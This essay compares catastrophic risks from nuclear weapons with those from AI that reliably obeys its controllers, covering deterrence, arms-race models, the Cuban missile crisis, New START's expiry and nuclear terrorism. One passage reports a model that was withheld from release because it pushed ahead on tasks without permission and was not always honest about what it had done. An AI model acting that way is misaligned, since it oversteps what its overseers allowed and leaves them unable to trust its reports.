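# What Nuclear History Says About the Ranking of Catastrophic Risks From AI That Obeys Its Controllers

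## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a risk to dominate?

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI often reason from the history of nuclear weapons. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could in principle harm a whole civilisation. Most of these comparisons concern remedies, such as treaties, inspectorates and safety rules. Fewer concern how the dangers rank. Nuclear weapons could have caused a catastrophe in several ways, including a war between governments, a bomb in the hands of terrorists, and an explosion that nobody ordered. On the usual view, war was by far the worst of these. If future AI systems also reliably do what their controllers tell them, war and arms racing between states might be their greatest dangers too.

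Which risk dominates affects where governments should put their effort. If war is the main danger, they should give priority to agreements with their rivals. If terrorism is, keeping the technology out of most people's hands matters more, and rival governments might cooperate on that.

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Nuclear weapons did what their controllers told them to do.
2. The largest danger from them was war between states, together with the arms racing that fed it.
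3. AI that reliably follows orders would share the features that made this so.
4. Therefore war between states would be the largest danger from such AI as well.

Obedience alone does not show which risk from AI is greatest. A rifle also does what its owner wants, and rifles do not threaten civilisations. Obedience removes the danger of a machine acting against everybody's wishes, but people can still cause harm with the machine, deliberately or by mistake, and obedience does not determine which people will. If war came first among nuclear dangers, other features of the weapon must have put it there, probably that few governments could make it, that those governments were rivals, and that each could ruin the other within hours. Nuclear history therefore supports ranking war first for obedient AI only if that AI shares these features and has no further feature that makes some other danger greater.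 It may have two such features, since software is easy to copy and AI, unlike a warhead, has uses throughout the economy.

### The weapons

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms and, in more powerful designs, from fusing light ones. Building one requires fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The warhead is the explosive device, which a missile or aircraft carries to the target. The missiles are kept in underground silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines.

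Nine states have such weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates their arsenals every year. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the world held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those stood on high alert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated, give the breakdown by country for 2026:

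| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The two totals agree because largely the same analysts produce them, so neither is an independent check on the other. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that they work mainly from what outsiders can observe of each state's forces and from estimates of how much fissile material it has produced. A better source was lost in February 2026, when New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed long-range forces, expired without a replacement. The figures for the smaller arsenals are rougher. Israel, for instance, has produced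 enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, and the estimate that it has 90 rests partly on how many aircraft and missiles it has to carry them.

This uncertainty does not change the broad picture. Two governments own about 86 per cent of the warheads. The total has fallen far below its 1986 peak of roughly 70,300, but the number available for use has begun to rise again.

These states rely on deterrence, trying to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker could not accept. The threat depends on being able to retaliate with the weapons that survive a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability. A state without one gives its enemy a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a successful surprise attack would disarm it. China, which long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, may now keep a few dozen with operational forces. Kristensen and Korda think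 this is meant to strengthen China's second-strike capability once it has a working early-warning system. Deterrence does not stop all fighting. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI judges probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

### Obedient AI

A bomb responds to its controllers in roughly the way a light switch does. An AI system given an order in ordinary language has to interpret it, choose how to carry it out and report back, and it can go wrong at each step. Comparing the two therefore requires a definition of obedience that covers all three steps.

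*Machines of Faithful Obedience*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), defines obedient AI in two parts. First, the AI follows the wording and intent of the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, and extends that intent sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. Second, people get an accurate account of its reasoning and actions whether they ask it, read its chain of thought (the steps a model writes out while working toward an answer) or inspect its internals. Barak says explicitly that such an AI need not love humanity and may be able to carry out harmful instructions.

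*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) describes something close to this as "personal intent aligned" AI. Alignment means getting an AI system to want, or at least do, what people want, and Herd distinguishes two kinds. An AI with value alignment would pursue what is good for people generally, and might refuse an order to start a war. An AI with intent alignment follows the orders it gets, and its goal is "a pointer to someone else's goals" (Herd, *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, 2024). He expects developers to build intent-aligned AI first, partly because following instructions looks easier to achieve, and partly because people who run such projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to everyone else's.

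In Herd's account the AI obeys a person or a small group, while in Barak's it can also obey written rules. Barak suggests that governments could be required to use AI that puts the constitution and other laws ahead of an official's orders. Such an AI would be of little help in a coup, so the difference matters for at least one of the dangers below. In this report, "obedient AI" covers both kinds and means AI that reliably does what its controllers intend and reports truthfully on what it does, whether the orders are good or bad.

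Barak expects AI systems to obey more and more reliably, but with no absolute guarantee. He compares this to cryptography, where a longer key can make a successful attack on the cipher as improbable as one likes, but real systems still fail because of faulty code or because nobody properly specified what "secure" meant. He also expects that some AI systems would obey bad people, or nobody, even after the technical problem was solved.

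Present systems do not meet the definition. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it did so because the model would push ahead on tasks without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done. The model therefore failed both parts of Barak's account.

The comparison assumes that this gap has been closed, in order to consider the dangers that come from people separately. It therefore leaves out disobedient AI, the danger that many researchers worry about most, and the argument doesn't show how large that danger is. Someone who thinks disobedient AI is the main threat could accept every step above and still think so.

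### The categories of risk

Five kinds of catastrophe are in play.

- Deliberate war: leaders knowingly decide to use the weapon.
- Inadvertent war: war begins because leaders wrongly believe they are under attack, or because they lose control of a crisis.
- Accidental detonation: a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, caused by a fault or mishap. Obedient AI has no exact equivalent. The nearest thing is serious damage from a residual error, such as a bug in the software around the model.
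- Non-state use: a terrorist group, or some other actor that is not a government, uses the weapon.
- Domination by one controller: a government, company or individual uses its command of the technology to subdue rivals or its own citizens, with or without a war.

"State war" here means both deliberate and inadvertent war. An arms race, in which each side builds up in reaction to the other, does harm by changing how likely and how bad the listed catastrophes are, so it is not a separate category.

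How the categories are defined affects the ranking. Suppose terrorists explode a bomb in a capital city, and the government mistakes it for an enemy strike and launches its missiles. Under these definitions, the deaths caused by the missiles count as inadvertent war. Counting them under non-state use instead would lower the figure for war. Combining the two kinds of war also gives state war an advantage over every category that is counted alone. Neither choice is wrong, but both favour the conclusion, and a ranking that depended on them would not be worth much.

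### Dominance

A risk dominates when it has the largest expected harm, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period multiplied by its severity. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented case | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation | 2% | 20,000 | 400 |
| Non-state use | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
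| State war | 0.1% | 500 million | 500,000 |

War is the rarest of the three risks but accounts for more than 99 per cent of the expected deaths. It would still account for more than non-state use unless its probability fell below one in 500,000 per year. Someone who lived in this invented world for a century should expect to see about two accidents and one terrorist bomb. They would also have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no war, so ranking the risks by experience would usually give the wrong order.

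The ranking can also flip even if the probabilities don't change. If the chance of non-state use stays at 1 per cent but its death toll rises from 100,000 to 100 million, its expected harm becomes a million deaths a year, twice that of war. With nuclear weapons, the death toll has a rough ceiling, because a group that stole or built a bomb would probably have only one. Much of the dispute is about whether obedient AI would have any such ceiling, since a group could copy it as many times as its hardware allowed.

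A regime that used obedient AI to make its rule permanent might kill rather few people and still belong among the worst outcomes. Herd puts "permanent dystopia" next to extinction. A ranking based only on deaths would put domination near the bottom by definition, so severity also has to include a lasting loss of freedom. Because there is no agreed way to weigh that loss against lives, any ranking that includes domination will be partly a value judgement.

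The dominant risk accounts for most of the expected harm, so it is a good place to start when deciding what to work on. But a smaller risk might be much easier to reduce, which could make it the better choice.

### What an analogy can prove

Most research on the nuclear comparison addresses questions other than how AI risks rank. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and reviewed 43 of them. She sorts them into four problem areas: how societies first govern a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these is the ranking of risks. The works on security come closest, since they deal partly with great-power conflict, but they mainly propose strategies for managing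 such dangers. The review may slightly understate how much has been written on ranking, because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, which would rule out an essay that only compared the dangers.

Critics of the analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and, like electricity, it has uses across most of the economy. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the comparison keeps much of its value. Nuclear strategy provides terms, such as "deterrence" and "stability", for describing rivalry in AI. Failed attempts to control nuclear technology serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and one lesson Hatz reports is that rivals will not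 accept a scheme that seems to lock in one country's lead. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because statesmen once took such proposals seriously for nuclear technology.

This is a fair defence of the analogy in general, but it does not support the argument about ranking. We can borrow the word "deterrence" without AI resembling a bomb, but we can conclude that AI's dangers fall in the same order as the bomb's only if the two are alike, at least in the respects that produced that order. Some of the differences may not matter here. Faster progress by itself, for instance, does not obviously favour one danger over another. But the ease of copying software, the role of private companies and the breadth of AI's uses all affect who could get the technology and what they would want it for, and the ranking was based on those two factors.

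Hatz also passes on two cautions from the work she reviewed, that history supplies no direct counterfactuals and that the nuclear age is a single case. Both make claims about causes hard to support. Nobody can rerun the years after 1945 with abundant fissile material to see whether terrorists, rather than governments, become the chief worry. The record can suggest which features of nuclear technology made war the greatest risk, and physics can support some of those suggestions, but extending them to a technology with different features requires arguing about each feature separately. Herd, who finds the nuclear stand-off "fairly similar" to a world of several obedient AIs, does this for the number of participants. He writes that humanity has survived the stand-off so far, "but with only nine participants to date".

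## Why did war between nuclear states become the main danger?

Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only the United States could have used nuclear weapons in a war. Once two hostile governments had them, a war could ruin both countries. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013), the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97 per cent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced between 1945 and 2013.

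Arms racing affected both how likely a war between nuclear states was and how many people it would have killed, but in different ways.

### Fear on both sides

A government that builds missiles only to deter an attack cannot prove this to its rival, because the same missiles could start a war. The rival has to plan for that possibility, so it builds missiles too. The first government sees this as hostile and builds more. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and military exercises can cause it as easily as weapons can. Every autumn NATO rehearses nuclear use in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which it describes as routine. In October 2026 a Russian ambassador said that the exercise, held near Russia's borders with troops from 17 countries, forced Russia to prepare a military response, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных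 испытаний в США* (2026).

Growing arsenals give countries a reason to attack only when an enemy could destroy the weapons before their owner used them. Suppose an enemy attack would do 100 units of damage to a country, but the country would suffer only 40 if it struck first, because it would destroy most of the enemy's missiles and face a weak reply. If neither side attacks, the damage is zero. A leader who cared only about limiting this damage would do better to strike first once the chance of an enemy attack passed 40 per cent. If the enemy instead kept its missiles in submarines and hardened silos, striking first might lead to 90 units of damage, and the threshold would rise to 90 per cent.

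That chance depends on what each side thinks the other fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether small initial probabilities of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side allows for the other's fear of it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how they could. Each leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for their own reasons. Each also thinks that every percentage point of risk the other perceives makes the other 0.8 points more likely to attack. The estimate then rises from 10 per cent to 18, then to 24.4, and eventually settles at 50. This is above the 40 per cent threshold for vulnerable weapons, so both leaders have a reason to strike, although neither wanted a war. If protected weapons lower the 0.8 to 0.1, the estimate settles at about 11 per cent, far below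 the 90 per cent threshold for such weapons.

Fear compounds only if each leader is unsure how much fear would lead the other to strike. If each knew that the other would never strike unless the other's fear of attack reached 40 per cent, a fear of 10 per cent would stay at 10. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

A country that would lose its missiles by waiting also has a reason to accept more false alarms. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. For a given budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that they would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory", as he put it in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

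Both superpowers eventually built nuclear forces that Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, describes as a triad of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. Neither could expect to destroy all three parts of the other's triad at once, so a surprise attack would almost certainly have brought massive retaliation.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the build-up of arms mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations as

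dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, measured in warheads, money or some other unit, and t is time, so dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure "fatigue", or how much the cost of a country's own arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h represent grievances, which push a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. They are negative when a country is content.

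Arms stop growing when both right-hand sides are zero. Provided ab and kl differ, this happens at exactly one point:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)  and  y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If fatigue outweighs mutual reaction (ab > kl), the balance is stable, and both countries drift back to it after a disturbance. If ab < kl, they move away from it ever faster.

In one stable case, both countries have a reaction coefficient of 0.2 per year, fatigue of 0.3 per year and a grievance worth 100 warheads a year. Then ab is 0.09 and kl is 0.04, and the arsenals balance at (30 + 20)/0.05 = 1,000 warheads each. With no warheads, each country builds 100 a year. At 500 warheads each, the reaction adds 100 a year, fatigue subtracts 150 and the grievance adds 100, so the rate falls to 50 a year, and it reaches zero at 1,000 warheads each.

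If only the reaction coefficient changes, from 0.2 to 0.4, the arms race becomes a runaway, because kl is then 0.16, more than ab. Each country adds 150 warheads a year when both have 500, and 200 a year when both have 1,000.

| Years from the start | Stable case, warheads each | Runaway case, warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 632 | 1,718 |
| 20 | 865 | 6,389 |
| 30 | 950 | 19,086 |

Two countries can enter an arms race without grievances. If the runaway coefficients stay the same but both countries are content, with g and h at −100, the balance is again at 1,000 warheads each, but it is unstable. Two countries that start with 900 each will disarm completely, while two that start with 1,100 each will have about 3,000 after thirty years. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people condemn as aggressive intentions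 "is really only defensiveness".

Richardson thought that Europe before 1914 was in this position. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199.2 million on defence in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points fell close to a straight line, which implied that reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 per year. The line reached zero at about £195 million. Richardson thought that good will between the two alliances, which he measured by their trade, could just have offset that much spending. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly higher. The fit is impressive but rests on only four points.

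Even the stable case can fail if governments react slowly. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) derives the longest lag a stable balance can withstand, which is a third of the limit an earlier author had calculated. In the stable example above, the new formula gives a limit of about 3.1 years, and designing and building a missile force can easily take longer. If the lag exceeds the limit, any difference between the two arsenals starts swings that keep growing.

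### The warhead record

The best-known arms race of all does not fit the equations well. These are the stockpiles listed in Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |

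The same source lists 30,062 Soviet warheads in 1980 and 39,197 in 1985. Its American figures after 1975 are doubtful. It lists 10,904 warheads for 1990, but the US Defense Department, quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, reported 22,217 for late 1989. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 10,000 warheads. According to Time magazine, the Soviet stockpile peaked at 40,159 in 1986, the same year as the world total.

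Until the mid-1960s the record looks roughly like a runaway race, with both arsenals growing fast. After that it contradicts the equations for any positive coefficients. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, so ky − ax + g was zero then. By 1975 the Soviet Union had about twice as many warheads as in 1967, which should have pushed the United States to build. The United States had fewer than in 1967, so fatigue should have held it back less. The American stockpile should therefore have grown after 1975, but by 1989 it had fallen by about 5,300 warheads.

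The explanation fails for the Soviet Union in the same way. The Soviet stockpile grew by about 1,100 warheads a year in the late 1960s and 2,200 a year in the late 1970s, although by then the American stockpile had shrunk and the Soviet one was already much larger. A delayed reaction to the American surge of 1955–65 might explain some of this growth, but not why the United States cut back.

Warhead counts may also be the wrong measure, because they ignore that the United States was replacing many small battlefield weapons with fewer, more accurate long-range ones. Most researchers have used military spending instead, with little more success. *Arms Race Modeling* reports that the two sides' spending was statistically independent in most of twelve supposed arms races. Smith's review also concludes that the evidence from spending over time is limited. India and Pakistan showed something like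 a Richardson process from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both went nuclear. Steady growth on both sides also does not prove that they were reacting to each other, since domestic arms industries and ministries could produce the same pattern.

Some writers went further and denied that the Soviet-American rivalry was an arms race at all. According to a Cold War essay republished by the think tank NIPP (2021), each country saw the other as its main adversary and followed the other's arms programmes "almost desperately", but this isn't enough to make a race. That seems too strict, given how often each government justified new weapons by pointing to the other. But the record does suggest that domestic pressures drove much of the buildup. Richardson would not have been very surprised, since he described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

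### The missile gap

In Richardson's equations, each side reacts to the other's actual arms, but real governments react to their estimates of those arms, and around 1960 those estimates were very inaccurate.

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts expected it to build such missiles quickly. In early 1960 they forecast that it would have 140 to 200 ready to launch by mid-1961. Officials worried that a force of that size could destroy American bombers on the ground, the vulnerability Schelling had written about. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap".

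The missile gap actually favoured the United States. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge, took hours to fuel and needed enormous launch sites, so the Soviet Union deployed only about four. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the belief that his country was ahead by boasting that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. Photographs from the first American spy satellites gradually corrected that belief. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, and the United States already had several times that number of long-range missiles on land and at sea.

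Kennedy had by then sped up American missile programmes. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles in submarines. The false estimate can't explain all of that, because most of the build-up came after officials knew the estimate was false. Politics and the armed services' demands kept the programmes large. The cause made little difference to Soviet leaders, who faced a growing American force either way. In October 1961 the American government also announced that it was ahead.

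### Cuba, October 1962

Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but plenty with a shorter range. In 1962 he secretly sent some of these to Cuba, both to protect a communist ally that the United States had tried to overthrow the year before and to cheaply improve the nuclear balance in the Soviet Union's favor. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

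An American spy plane photographed the Soviet launch sites in Cuba on 14 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, favoured bombing the sites and then invading. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October while demanding that the missiles be removed. On 27 October Soviet troops in Cuba, acting without an order from Moscow, shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs again urged Kennedy to attack within days. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

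Washington underestimated the forces an invading army would have met in Cuba. American intelligence estimated that there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were about 42,000. They had almost 100 short-range nuclear weapons for battlefield use (tactical nuclear weapons), including warheads for coastal cruise missiles and for rockets that could hit a landing beach. American planes had photographed a launcher that could fire such rockets, but nobody in Washington knew that nuclear warheads for it were in Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned this at a conference in Havana in 1992. Moscow had told its commander not to use these weapons without permission, but no lock prevented his troops from doing so. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, he would have believed he was starting a conventional war.

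The Americans also did not know that Soviet submarines near the blockade carried nuclear torpedoes. Scouras calls the incident aboard one of them, the B-59, perhaps the most serious of the Cold War. When American ships dropped depth charges to force the submarine to the surface, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. The story became public only in 2002 and rests mainly on the recollection of one officer aboard, so the details are uncertain.

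Neither leader wanted a nuclear war that week, and each made concessions to avoid one. War would most plausibly have started through a decision taken in ignorance or through junior officers under pressure, which this report calls inadvertent war. Strategists at the time mostly prepared for a massive, planned surprise attack. Scouras argues from evidence released since then that close calls, accidents and misunderstandings were more likely to lead to nuclear use than a calculated decision was.

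### What racing did to the odds and to the toll

The build-up made a possible war much worse. In 1950 the Soviet Union had five bombs, and a war would have resembled the Second World War with some nuclear attacks added. By 1961, according to Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their own war plan to kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China within hours and 325 million within six months. Hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the first atomic weapons, account for much of the change. Beyond a few thousand warheads, each extra one would have added fewer deaths, because both sides had few new cities left to target.

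The effect of larger arsenals on the probability of war is harder to determine, and sometimes they reduced it. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can be a reason to allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy silo, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly. If a treaty allows each side 100 missiles, an attack leaves about 50. If it allows 1,000, an attack leaves about 500, so striking first is pointless. But improvements to the missiles can remove this protection. If each missile carries four warheads, an attacker can aim four at every silo, leaving about 62 of the 1,000, fewer than the 100 needed. The danger can therefore depend more on the kind of weapon than on the number.

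An arms race that is stable by Richardson's condition could still leave both sides with vulnerable weapons, and a runaway race could leave both secure. Smith also distinguishes the stability of the build-up from strategic stability. The historical link between arms races and war is loose. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. The political scientist James Fearon models racing states as making choices, whereas Richardson's states react automatically. Fearon finds that a race between unequal rivals may end in war or in peace, and that it perhaps tends to become somewhat more dangerous as it goes on. The Cuban missile crisis suggests one way the danger could grow, since the side that was behind gambled to catch up.

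Racing thus raised the expected harm from nuclear war mainly by making such a war more severe. Scouras objects to multiplying likelihood by consequences in this way. He argues that a rare war and a more frequent terrorist attack call for different policies, and that a single product hides the difference. He is right about policy, and it is easy to keep both numbers in view. But people who want to know which danger is larger still have to combine the two somehow.

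### Did deterrence keep the peace?

It may seem odd to call war the main danger of nuclear weapons if they prevented war between the great powers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win without losing too much, and that they are often wrong. He thought leaders could not make that mistake against a nuclear-armed enemy, because the damage from even a few surviving warheads would outweigh any gain. He concluded that even a small force deters, and that an arms race beyond that point wastes money but adds little danger. Waltz later wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

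In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis asked why the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other in four decades of hostility. He credited nuclear weapons, but also the simplicity of a world with two great powers, spy satellites that made surprise harder, and how little the two economies depended on each other. He gave deterrence less credit than Waltz did.

In a debate with Waltz published as a book in 1995, Scott Sagan objected that Waltz treated states as single, careful decision-makers, when large organisations actually handle the weapons. Sagan argued that military organisations have their own habits and interests. Some American officers in the early 1950s favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. The US Navy's leaders were at first unenthusiastic about missile submarines, and civilians had to push for what became the most survivable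 part of the American force. Sagan added that organisations make mistakes that no leader intends. Waltz answered that no country had launched a preventive war against a nuclear power, and that an attacker could never be sure of destroying even a small arsenal.

The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to both Waltz and Sagan. Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back because they feared nuclear war, as Waltz would expect. The downing of the spy plane and the events on the B-59 fit Sagan's account better. So does the fighting at Kargil in 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, although that war stayed limited.

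The dispute matters for the ranking because Waltz claimed that deterrence brought the probability of nuclear war close to zero. A nuclear war would be so deadly that it would stay at the top of the ranking unless its probability really was close to zero, not just low. Sagan's argument is a reason to doubt that it ever got that low, because organisations make errors that keep the chance of war above some minimum, however cautious their leaders are. Four decades without a war cannot show how high that minimum was, since the record would look the same if the risk had been small or if it had been large and the world had been lucky.

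### After New START

The treaty limits that slowed the competition have expired. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It left out stored warheads and short-range weapons, so it covered well under half of either stockpile. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply to Russia before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On 5 February 2026, the day it expired, he called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated".

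American officials also say that the treaty included too few nuclear powers. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported. China, whose arsenal is much smaller, replies that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first.

Although Richardson's equations fit poorly, they help show why a third competitor could matter. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. In the stable example above, two countries settle at 1,000 warheads each. If a third country with the same coefficients joins and each country reacts to both others, the total reaction doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while fatigue stays at 0.3, so the example becomes the runaway case. The Federation of American Scientists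 estimates that military stockpiles are already growing in China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and the United Kingdom, and possibly in Russia.

Testing has become another source of suspicion. In the autumn of 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy does the nuclear testing, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. The United States has accused Russia and China of testing secretly. To get better at detecting such tests, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel, imitating a "decoupled" nuclear test, which takes place in a cavity large enough to muffle the shock (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

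Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said in November 2026 that the Americans had offered no evidence, and that Russia would respond if any country tested. Russia has not acknowledged a nuclear explosion since 24 October 1990, but it withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, and the United States and China never ratified it, as Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports. As with the missile gap, a government could start testing because it wrongly believed its rival was doing so.

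On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Xi proposed a crisis communication channel. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that they announced no limits on weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) quoted Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, as saying that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. The leaders' declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

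## Why has no terrorist group used a nuclear weapon?

Unlike the governments in the arms races described above, terrorist groups cannot make their own nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, none has ever obtained one, though at least two have seriously tried. In 2004 a prominent expert thought it more likely than not that a group would succeed within ten years, but more than twenty years have passed and no group is known to have done so.

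### The need for fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb requires, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent, so producing it takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and separating it from used fuel takes another large plant. Governments have needed years to build such plants, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material, buy it from a thief or persuade a government to hand it over.

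Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, call the difficulty of getting nuclear material the main barrier. They think a technically sophisticated group could perhaps build a crude bomb if it had the material. The political scientist John Mueller gives more weight to the organisation and secrecy needed for the rest of the work. A group would have to recruit people with rare skills and keep them all loyal for months or years, while police in several countries searched for the stolen material and offered large rewards. Choosing people for their loyalty would reduce the risk of leaks, but Mueller (2010) notes in *Atomic Obsession* that it would tend to produce a less competent team.

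Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government, is much more worried about nuclear terrorism than Mueller, but he agrees that organisation is an obstacle. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) writes that after 2001 more people had a motive to attack the United States, and weapons and targets were easy to find, but terrorists lacked people who could plan and run a complicated operation. Al-Qaeda's progress with ordinary bombs seems to have depended on one man.

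A government could spare a group most of this work by giving it a finished weapon. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) considers this extremely unlikely in almost all circumstances. The government would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it did not control. If they used it against the United States or an ally, investigators might well trace it to the government, and the retaliation would almost certainly bring that government down, though a regime that already expected to fall would have less to lose.

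### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried and failed to buy what it needed for a nuclear weapon on the black market. Its nuclear ambitions ended when Japanese police arrested its leaders after the cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Al-Qaeda's effort lasted longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a CIA team found that the group had a dedicated nuclear programme, whose head reported to Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. In the weeks before the attacks, bin Laden and al-Zawahiri had discussed nuclear weapons at length with two leading Pakistani weapons scientists. American intelligence agencies judged that a crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's abilities if it could get the material, but it never did. In 2002 and 2003, after losing its bases in Afghanistan, it tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed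 were Russian nuclear weapons. By then American forces and their allies were hunting its members, and over the following years they killed or captured most of the people who had organised the 2001 attacks. Allison attributes much of the failure of al-Qaeda's plans to this campaign, because survivors busy hiding had little time to plot.

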